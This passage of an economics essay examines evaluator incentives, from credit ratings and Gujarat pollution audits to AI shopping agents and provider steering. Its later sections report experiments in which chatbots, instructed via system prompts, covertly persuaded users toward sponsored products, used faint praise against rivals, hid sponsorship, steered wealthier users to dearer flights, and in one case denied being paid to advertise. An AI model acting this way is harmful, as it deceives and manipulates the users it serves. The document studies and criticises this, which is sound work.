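The agencies kept nearly all of their market share. They accounted for 96% of ratings in 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). In more recent official figures cited by Egan-Jones, a smaller rival, S&P has half of all ratings and Moody's has 31.7%. Ratings last for years, so these shares would change slowly even if customers were leaving, but there is little sign of a mass departure.

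Of the four conditions for reputational discipline, only buyers' ability to go elsewhere clearly failed. Everybody knew which agencies had issued the bad ratings, and the agencies couldn't escape their records by changing their names. But investors had few alternatives, and issuers still needed ratings from firms that investors and regulators recognized.

Supervision is tighter now, but the conflict of interest remains. The SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, reports that a senior employee involved in sales at one small agency discussed with an analyst the need to take certain actions on numerous ratings. The agency then convened a rating committee at short notice to take them. The law still prevents the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings, but the SEC can limit an agency's dependence on any one client. An agency may not rate a client that provides 10% or more of its annual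 revenue, and in March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from that rule (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026). An agency with 50 issuers as clients can satisfy the rule even though all 50 want high ratings.

### Changing who pays in Gujarat

The best evidence that payment affects what evaluators report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, for which an outside auditor visits three times to measure pollution. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors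 were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment.
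- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in both groups.

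Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

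Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where it was paid from the pool. So even if more honest auditors volunteered for the new system, that doesn't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine, since the plants had a record of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

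This is stronger evidence of a real improvement than that from the Los Angeles restaurant grades, because the researchers chose the plants at random and measured the pollution independently. The regulator's power to punish presumably mattered too. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

### Readers' money and sellers' commissions

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, buys the products it tests and relies mainly on subscriptions and donations. It also earns affiliate commissions, which a seller pays when a reader follows a link from the site and buys something. Many other review sites depend on these commissions. If two mattresses each cost $1,000, and one seller pays the site $50 per sale while the other pays $150, the site earns three times as much when a reader buys the second. It earns nothing by telling a reader that her old mattress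 is fine.

In 2016 the mattress company Casper sued Sleepopolis, a review site that earned commissions from Casper's competitors, and accused it of misleading readers. In 2017 Casper helped finance another company's purchase of the site. Readers looking for an independent opinion were then relying on a site whose owner had taken a mattress maker's money. This one case doesn't show how often commissions change a ranking.

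The evidence from credit ratings is more systematic. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues summarize, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the money involved. It is uncertain how far this finding applies to mattress reviews, but the incentive is similar.

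Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification can inform a market better when sellers buy it than when buyers do. If any seller can get a certificate, a seller without one probably has something to hide, but buyers can't infer anything about quality from a missing certificate when they order the certificates themselves. A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from keeping the market opaque, because people won't pay for information they can get for free. A subscription site has the same reason to keep its ratings behind a paywall. But the argument for seller payment depends on honest certificates, and the AAA ratings on subprime mortgages were too unreliable for buyers to infer much from a missing rating.

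### Making honesty pay

Changing who paid the auditors would probably not have been enough in Gujarat. The experiment introduced its reforms together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but Duflo and colleagues explain why each depends on the others. If nobody re-checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe. Re-checks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. And an auditor assigned at random would still skip work if the fee didn't cover its cost. Some evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy helped in its own right, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began.

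Re-checking a small share of an evaluator's work can be enough to catch falsification. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An AI evaluator that makes millions of recommendations could be even easier to catch, provided the checker can establish what the right recommendation was. A checker can measure pollution, but may not be able to establish which mattress is best for somebody with a bad back.

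Anyone could eventually check mortgage ratings against actual defaults, but the defaults came too late to deter the people involved. Levin describes a banker who answered a question about a deal's terms with "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". Agencies now have to publish their rating histories so that outsiders can compare ratings with later results, but the SEC found in its 2024 examinations that one large agency had left out a significant number of ratings for several years.

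The United States considered a system for credit ratings much like the one in Gujarat. Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to the 2010 financial reform bill that would have had a board, rather than the issuer, choose the agency to rate a complex security. Congress replaced the amendment with a requirement that the SEC study the idea. The SEC delivered its study in December 2012, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

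## What AI evaluators reward and what becomes of brands

Credit rating agencies and pollution auditors could examine what they were judging, but an AI evaluator can't try out a mattress. It relies on what other people have written and on how shops present their goods, so its effect on brands depends on how it uses that material. It could replace brand reputation by judging every mattress on its specifications. It could assess reputation better than buyers do by going through thousands of reviews that they don't have time to read. Or it could amplify reputation by repeating the brand names that come up most often.

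### Second-hand evidence

An AI evaluator's judgment comes partly from its training text, the writing its underlying model learned from. If thousands of articles praise a mattress brand, the model will tend to associate that brand with good mattresses, and it may keep doing so after the company switches to cheaper foam. Many evaluators also search the web when a buyer asks a question, which brings in newer articles and customer reviews. Retailers supply some evaluators with product feeds, which are structured lists of prices, sizes and other details. A shopping agent that browses a shop also reads the page itself, including the order of the products and any badges on them.

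Only some of this information describes what happened to people who used the product. A review might report that the foam sagged in its third year, but the seller wrote the product description before any customer had slept on the mattress. Product feeds also contain less than an evaluator needs. Modern Retail (2026) reports that brands would have to add far more context about every product, and that merchants consider some of this information proprietary. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, expects some merchants to resist.

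### An experiment in a mock shop

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, has the most detailed evidence on how shopping agents choose. They built a mock online shop called ACES, which displays eight products of one type in two rows of four and lists each product's title, price, star rating and number of reviews. The agent gets a picture of the page and an instruction, such as to buy a good stapler for a typical person with no particular requirements.

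Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly chose one to four products to label "Sponsored", meaning that the seller pays for promotion, and another to receive an "Overall Pick" badge, the shop's endorsement. Because the badge was assigned at random, a product that sold better with it must have done so because of the badge. In a real shop, better products might earn more badges.

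To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a standard choice model. It gives each product j a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and review count, plus whatever else makes that product attractive. The chance that the agent buys it is

P_j = exp(U_j) / Σ_k exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. A feature that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(β). For GPT-4.1, the Overall Pick badge added 0.802, and exp(0.802) is about 2.23. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The badge raises them to 0.248, which is a chance of 19.9%.

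The main results cover between 3,700 and 4,000 choices by each of three models from 2025. If an agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, each of these changes alone moves that figure to:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

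A 1% price increase cut a product's sales by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, which is close to estimates for human shoppers. So far, the AI evaluators seem to choose as a sensible customer would, preferring cheap, well-reviewed products and giving little weight to advertising.

The effect of position is harder to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to buy a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. This is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in a list. It can be measured by how much a seller could raise the price after moving to the top row without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row added 1.224 to the score and the price effect was 1.623, so the price could rise by a factor of exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.13, which is an increase of 113%. The equivalent increase was 91% for GPT-4.1 and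 only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructions to ignore position made little difference.

By the same measure, a price cut of only 8% would offset the penalty from the Sponsored label with Claude Sonnet 4. Paying for an advertisement in the top row is therefore still a bargain.

An AI evaluator can take much of its judgment of quality from another evaluator, as the agent did from the marketplace's Overall Pick badge. When the researchers replaced the picture of the page with a plain text list, the badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to more than 55% with every model.

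A buyer can weaken this effect by saying what she wants. When the agent was also told that the user was price-sensitive and that it should ignore position, the badge had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1. In more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 models, MIT Media Lab researchers likewise found that agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a hard rule.

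The wording of a product's title also matters. Besbes and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's title without inventing any features, and the product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In three quarters of the cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but in a few it exceeded 20 points.

### When the model changes

Agents have become better at tests with a clear right answer, though unevenly. In one test the eight products were identical except that one cost 10% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one in 32.5% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it. But when one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents noticed the better offer but dismissed it, for example as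 a display error.

Most purchases have no clear right answer, and for these a new version of a model can change which products sell best. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished model. The products stayed the same, but the Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watch purchases fell by 25.1 percentage points, and the best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper both changed. The preview had slightly disfavored products in the top row, whereas the finished model favored them.

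Besbes and colleagues have since extended the study to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents still penalized sponsored products, favored those the shop endorsed and varied in how they responded to a product's position. Newer models have replaced these too, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a particular evaluator behaves today.

This instability weakens reputational discipline even if no evaluator is biased towards bad products. In the olive oil example, the producer saved D = $3 a bottle by diluting and needed a premium of $0.30 to stay honest at an interest rate of 10%. That assumed that an honest producer keeps her customers forever. If she has a chance u each year of losing them for good because of a model update, her future margin is worth less, and honesty pays only if

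(1 − u) × m / (r + u) ≥ D

If u is 20%, the premium has to be about $1.13, nearly four times as much, because a producer who expects to lose her place anyway has less reason to protect it.

### First in the list, first to reply

Studies disagree about how serious position bias is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an agent choosing between two products took the first one in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when little else set them apart. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), moving a hotel from first to fifth place lowered its chance of being recommended by 3.7 percentage points on average, but most models were nearly neutral. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

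Studies also conflict on how agents compare with people. The MIT researchers found humans far less sensitive than agents to order, price, ratings and nudges. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which most models showed low position bias and humans showed more.

Position bias may depend partly on how much computation an agent uses for each choice. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position effects were concentrated among agents set to low reasoning effort. They suggest that once people delegate the search, what a listing displays may matter more than its position. If low reasoning effort does increase position bias, a free assistant that its provider runs as cheaply as possible is probably more exposed to it than an expensive one.

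These experiments gave an agent a complete list of options, but in a live market offers can arrive one at a time. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where assistants acting for customers deal with agents acting for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search system worked perfectly, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model strongly favored the first proposal it received, which gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality.

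In such a market, a restaurant would attract far more customers by spending money on a faster sales agent than on better food. This bias towards fast replies is arguably worse than a bias towards the top of a page, because a marketplace can at least put good products at the top, whereas a quick reply has no obvious connection to good cooking. But it looks easier to fix, since an AI provider could make the assistant wait for several offers before comparing them.

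### Best sellers and top brands

ACES agents choose from eight preselected products. When a person asks a chatbot for a T-shirt, the chatbot also has to find the candidates, and famous brands seem to have an advantage at that stage.

Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment in which 265 participants each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use ordinary online search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to push users towards more expensive products within the budget.

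Participants who used AI spent more than those who searched on their own. The increase was largest with the modified ChatGPT, at over a euro on average, or about 7% of the budget. Their purchases did not have higher Amazon ratings. Participants who used AI also reported less trust and found the task harder, so greater confidence in the advice doesn't explain the extra spending.

Zac and Gal trace it mainly to which products people saw. Amazon's search favors best sellers, while the AI systems drew attention to established top brands, which often cost more. In large-scale simulations, a few established brands dominated the top recommendations. The modified ChatGPT also used slightly warmer language, suggesting for instance that a better shirt might save money in the long run.

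The result for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini matters more here than the result for the version built to upsell. Zac and Gal's account gives no separate figure for either and reports only that the effect was smaller. It also measures quality by user ratings, which can miss differences such as durability. A €13 shirt might outlast a €9 one by two years while both have 4.4 stars, because most reviewers haven't owned theirs for that long. Some of the spending may also have come from people who found the task harder and settled for the first acceptable shirt.

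Recommending well-known brands may be reasonable for an evaluator that can't test products. Klein and Leffler argue that a firm that has spent heavily on its name has more to lose by cheating. But an AI system trained on years of articles and advertising can't easily distinguish a brand that customers rewarded for making good shirts from one that is merely famous. If it recommends both, buyers who follow its advice will pay a premium for fame even if they had never heard of either brand.

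Current models don't all favor the same products. *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026), from the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space, tested seven configurations of leading models on 161 buying scenarios, each phrased six ways. It reports that all the models shared one dominant first choice in 28 scenarios, or about 17%. Its examples include coding agents and other software tools, whose buyers may differ a good deal from mattress shoppers.

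A famous name may also matter less once the evaluator has made its recommendation. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to their later browsing. Among people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it, 7.2% searched for it on Google in the week after the recommendation, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. Visits to the brand's site rose from 3.1% to 5.5%, and visits to its products at retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Interest in rival brands that the same answer left out rose by at most 0.6 percentage points.

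The effect was about as large for obscure brands as for well-known ones, and being named third led to as many searches as being named first. An unknown mattress company may therefore gain as much from a recommendation as a famous one, if it can get into the answer. BCG estimates that AI introduced people to new brands in most AI-assisted purchases, which suggests that some unknown companies do get in, although a brand can be new to the buyer and still have plenty of coverage online.

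Both authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells analysis of how brands fare in AI answers and benefits if companies think those answers matter. They don't disclose the size of their panel. They also didn't observe any purchases or assign recommendations at random, so some people may already have been leaning towards the brand when they asked. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the comparison was with rivals in the same answer.

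### A hearing for unknown sellers

Economists have also made a strong case that AI evaluators will improve markets. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from transaction costs, the time and effort people spend finding products, comparing them and agreeing terms. The economist Ronald Coase argued that these costs shape how firms and markets work. If software can search with almost no time or effort, a buyer no longer has to stop after three shops or rely on a name she recognizes.

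One benefit is better matching, because an AI model can work from a plain-language description and fill in what the buyer left out. In one example, a person looking for online tasks wrote that he never took any that involved recording audio. A model could reasonably infer that he would dislike recording video too. A mattress buyer can mention her back, her budget and her hot bedroom in one sentence, which a shop's search filters would handle poorly.

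Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to resist advertising that carries no information, and to expose pricing that relies on customers' mistakes, such as phone contracts that don't suit the people who sign them. As demand shifts towards better value, firms would earn more by improving the product and less by persuading people to want it.

New sellers whose quality can be checked would gain the most. In Shapiro's model, a new olive oil producer had to sell her first good bottle at a loss of $3. If an independent laboratory tests every batch and the evaluator reads the results, she can charge the full $8 from the first day. Buyers also wouldn't need to pay an extra $0.30 to keep the oil pure, because the test would expose dilution before the sale.

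How much of this happens depends on how close real evaluators come to the agents Shahidi and colleagues describe, which consider every option with complete information. ACES agents fell well short of that with only eight products on one page. Shahidi and colleagues point out that price differences between shops survived the internet, contrary to what many economists expected, partly because sellers made their prices harder to compare. They also warn that an assistant supplied by a marketplace may ignore what other marketplaces sell, or favor whatever suits its owner.

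*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an AI assistant includes the best product and ranks it correctly, but the alternative shown beside it leads the buyer to switch to a worse one. For instance, a $1,500 mattress can look reasonable next to a $3,000 one, even if the buyer would be happier with an $800 one. Letting a shopping agent choose removes this distortion, but whether buyers end up better off depends on how the market adjusts.

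### What happens to quality

An evaluator that replaces reputation with specifications would reward whatever is listed. A mattress company would compete on foam density, price and warranty length, and buyers would benefit if those figures were accurate. But if the evaluator ignored the company's record, the company could skimp on anything unlisted without losing future recommendations. Its glue and stitching could get worse even as every listed figure improved. The problem would be worst for credence goods, because specifications cover so little of their quality.

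An evaluator that reads reputation well has the opposite effect. Suppose 200 people a year buy an olive oil, and each has a 1% chance of noticing dilution and writing about it. If the producer risked losing only the buyers who noticed, it would need a premium of $30 to stay honest. The chance that at least one of the 200 complains is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the evaluator finds the complaint and warns later buyers, the premium needed falls to 0.10 × $3 / 0.87, or about $0.35.

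Human shoppers could read the same complaint, but the eBay postcard experiment suggests that many probably wouldn't. A single complaint is also weak evidence, and a competitor could easily exploit an evaluator that dropped sellers over one. The calculation is therefore an upper bound on the benefit of careful reading. The ACES results suggest that part of this benefit is achievable, since an extra 0.1 stars raised sales by at least half. An increase that large gives sellers as strong a reason to fake better ratings as to earn them.

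Amplifying reputation slows the punishment down. If an evaluator relies on old praise, a producer can dilute her oil for n years before the recommendations stop. She saves D in each of those years and loses her margin only afterwards, so honesty pays if

m ≥ D × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

With a delay of one year, this gives the original premium of $0.30. The required premium rises to $0.99 with a delay of three years and $1.83 with five. A longer delay makes it more profitable to buy a respected brand and cut its quality, as in Shapiro's account of milking a reputation. The owner can keep collecting the premium from people who have never tried the product and rely only on a chatbot trained on data from when it was good.

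All of these effects can occur in one purchase. The evidence suggests that evaluators rely on familiar names when they come up with candidates, and on ratings, prices and badges when they compare listings. A good mattress from an unknown brand could then win any comparison it entered and still sell badly because it rarely made the shortlist.

No premium is large enough to discipline a seller if bad outcomes never reach the evaluator. A buyer whose mattress sags in its third year may get a refund, complain to a friend or put up with it, but she is unlikely to find the old conversation and report the result. A review she wrote in the first month won't cover it either. If only a quarter of the complaints about olive oil reach the evaluator, a 10% chance of exposure becomes 2.5% and the required premium rises from $3 to $12.

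The shop can't easily pass the news on either, because it often doesn't know that an AI evaluator was involved. A follow-up study, *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), tracked visits to 20 large online retailers. In the day after an assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of people's visits to that store showed no sign of coming through the assistant's link. More than half followed a web search, often for the exact product the assistant had named. When one of these shoppers returns a faulty mattress, the shop records a problem with the mattress and perhaps with its manufacturer, but nothing about the assistant's advice.

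A shopping agent that makes the purchase itself could do better, because it would have a record of its purchases and could learn whether the buyer returned them. Returns alone would mostly catch faults that appear within the return period, so a company could still save money by using foam that wears out soon afterward. To catch later faults, AI providers could also ask people months later how a recommendation turned out.

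## Steering by the company that runs the evaluator

The agents in the ACES shop favored the top row of the page without being told to. An AI provider that earns money from sellers has a reason to add preferences of its own. Steering means pushing a user towards an option because it benefits someone other than the user. The rating agencies did this by inflating their ratings, and an AI provider could also do it in several other ways.

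### Where a provider can intervene

Suppose a mattress company pays a chatbot's provider $150 for each sale, while a better mattress from another company earns the provider nothing. The simplest way for the provider to favor the first mattress is to add an instruction to the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users normally don't see this text, and a single sentence in it may be enough. Any business that builds a shopping assistant on another company's model can add such a sentence too.

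A provider can also steer the answer before the model writes anything. If the evaluator first searches the web or a catalog, whoever controls the ranking decides which products the model reads about. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that users can't see this bias, because the answer looks the same as one based on a neutral search. A provider can steer a shopping agent even earlier by limiting where it searches. If an agent looks for hotels on only one booking site, it won't consider hotels listed only on other sites.

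The chatbot's choice of questions also affects what it recommends. If the sponsor's mattress stays cool and a rival's gives better support, a chatbot that asks about hot nights but never about the buyer's back will tend to recommend the sponsor's. It can also describe the sponsor's mattress warmly and at length and the rival's in half a sentence, or leave out the rival's entirely, or fail to mention that the sponsor's sags. Omissions are hard to police because there is no sentence to label "Sponsored".

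Finally, a provider can train the preference into the model. Training adjusts a model to produce answers that score well on some measure. If that measure counts sales that earn a commission, the model could learn to favor products that pay one, even if nobody instructs it to. This would probably be the hardest method to prove, because the preference would be spread across billions of numbers in the model rather than written in a system prompt that an employee could leak or a court could demand. The experiments on steering described here all use written instructions, which outside researchers can supply themselves.

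### An experiment with e-books

The best evidence on how well steering works comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly selected a fifth of the titles each person saw to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone choosing without any influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

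One group used an ordinary search engine that put two sponsored titles at the top of each page of ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that retrieved five books at a time and ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Only the labeled group knew that some titles were sponsored.

| Group | What the system did | Chose a sponsored title | Detection accuracy |
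|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed sponsored titles first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed sponsored titles first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | Tried to persuade people to choose sponsored titles | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labeled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | Tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

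Moving from search to chat made little difference, and the gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The instruction to persuade made a very large difference. Assuming it put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of about 47% of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly.

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether the system had pushed them towards any books, and if so, which ones. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the persuasion group, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so the group's average detection accuracy was about 0.18 (0.223 × 0.80). The low average was mostly due to people who didn't suspect any bias.

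Suspicion is also a poor signal for catching a dishonest provider. The published scores imply that about 12% of people in the search group and 10% in the chat placement group reported bias. The figure was 14.6% with concealed persuasion. A provider could plausibly dismiss complaints at that rate as normal.

Salvi and colleagues regard concealed persuasion as the most worrying version. Compared with chat placement, open persuasion added 34.4 percentage points to sponsored choices and 14.3 to detection accuracy, while concealed persuasion added 13.8 and 5.9. Both increases were 2.4 to 2.5 times as large with open persuasion, which suggests that the models hid their persuasion largely by persuading less. Concealment would still suit a provider that wanted to keep complaints too few to attract journalists.

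### Praise and faint praise

Salvi and colleagues coded every conversation in the three persuasion groups to see how the chatbots persuaded people. With open persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives or emotional language beyond the catalog description for nearly all sponsored titles but few others. Sponsored titles also got 67 more words on average than the others. Claims that contradicted the catalog were rare and appeared only 3 percentage points more often for sponsored titles.

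The models also described unsponsored books less favorably. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books than for sponsored ones, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to be interested were 42 points more common. Conversations with many of these caveats and flat descriptions were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice. This is a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics. Praise was nearly universal, so the data can't show how much it contributed.

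Faint praise would be hard to challenge in a real market. "Some people find it a little firm" is true of almost any mattress. The company that makes the mattress would never see the conversation, and a buyer could tell the remark was unfair only by comparing it with what the chatbot wrote about every other product.

### Low stakes

Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1 instead. In each group, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which titles were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, 3.2 in the chat placement group and about 5 in each of the three persuasion groups.

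Most people who had kept their book stood by it, and Salvi and colleagues conclude from this that persuasion produced real conviction. But only about a third of people had kept their book initially, so a net drop of 5 percentage points means roughly one in seven of those who kept it changed their minds.

The offer also shows that little was at stake. Books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar, so they may not have cared much which book they picked. Somebody spending $1,000 on a mattress would presumably be harder to push. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. But participants had used this chatbot for only a few minutes, and people may be less guarded with an assistant they have relied on for a year.

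The experiment also provides little evidence about harm. The software assigned sponsorship at random among books that matched the person's request, so people who followed the chatbot's recommendation got a book that suited them about as well as the others would have. But a real sponsor might pay for promotion because its product wouldn't sell well without it.

### What "Sponsored" labels do

The usual remedy for hidden advertising is to label it. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored title without labels, and 55.5% did with labels and a warning, a difference that is not statistically significant. Given the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the labeled group took part about three weeks after the unlabeled one. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half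 of people would still have chosen a sponsored title.

The detection score of 35.1% in this group probably understates how many people saw the labels. Someone can read "Sponsored" next to a book and still think the chatbot is giving an honest opinion. Some chatbots encouraged this belief by presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality. When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards, people in the labeled group abandoned their books about as often as those who had seen no labels, so they had evidently not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels.

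*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that many people don't notice an ad label. In the study, 179 people spent about half an hour on everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. The chatbot either carried no advertising, worked products into its answers without saying so, or worked them in and put a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an ad. About half of the 58 people who had the link didn't notice it, and only a few clicked it.

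More people, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the advertising, and most of them wanted an answer without the ads. Asking doesn't always work. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabeled ads rated it as more helpful and credible than people who used it without ads. Some mistook the product links for sources. The version with labeled ads scored worse than the one with unlabeled ads. Each version had only about 30 users, so the ratings are rough, and the models tested are now old. But if the pattern holds, providers have an incentive not to disclose their advertising, because they would lose trust that a competitor that hides its ads would keep.

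*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) suggests that one warning sign of an advertisement is a brand that isn't widely known. Models learn famous names from their training text, so an obscure one is more likely to appear because somebody paid for it. This is reasonable advice for spotting advertisements, but it would also penalize good companies that are little known.

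### Dearer flights

The e-book chatbots had clear instructions to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave models a milder instruction and made it costly for the user if they followed it. They identify seven conflicts between a provider and a user. A model might:

- recommend the dearer of two equivalent products
- interrupt a purchase to suggest a sponsored alternative
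- describe a sponsored product too favorably
- hide the sponsorship
- hide a drawback, such as a high price
- push a paid service for a task it could do itself
- promote something harmful

Most of the tests take place on an imaginary flight-booking site that earns extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt contains a request to prioritize those airlines but leaves the decision to the model. In the first test, the model chooses between two flights, and the sponsored one costs about twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

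In the second test, the user has already chosen an unsponsored flight and asks the model to book it. Wu and colleagues counted how often the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and how often it then failed to mention the sponsorship. These are the results for five of the newer models:

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
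|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

The rates are ranges because they varied with how wealthy the user seemed and, for some models, with how much the model reasoned before answering. Companies have since replaced these models, so the differences between models matter more than the exact figures.

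Models that protected the user's money did not necessarily disclose the sponsorship. Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight least often. It almost never described that flight more favorably than the one the user had asked for, but it also hardly ever mentioned the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed the sponsorship most often, but it promoted the sponsored flight every time and nearly always described it more favorably. No model gave false facts about either flight, and the newer models rarely hid the price.

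The disclosure figures are the least certain. In the second test, Wu and colleagues used another AI, GPT-4o, to classify the answers. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on other models and had three different AI judges classify the same 1,000 answers. GPT-4o found undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of them, while the open model gpt-oss-120b found it in only 5%. The judges' estimates of how often models recommended the more expensive flight also differed, at 47%, 65% and 71%.

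### Richer and poorer travelers

Wu and colleagues included details in each request, such as the user's occupation, that hinted at the user's wealth. On average, models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% to those who seemed poor. The gap was 2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and far larger for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither group gets anything extra for the higher price, although a few hundred dollars may matter less to a surgeon than to a cleaner.

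Some open models did the reverse in the second test. With reasoning switched on, Llama 4 Maverick brought up the sponsored flight for 53% of poorer travelers and 31% of richer ones, and Qwen3 Next showed a similar gap.

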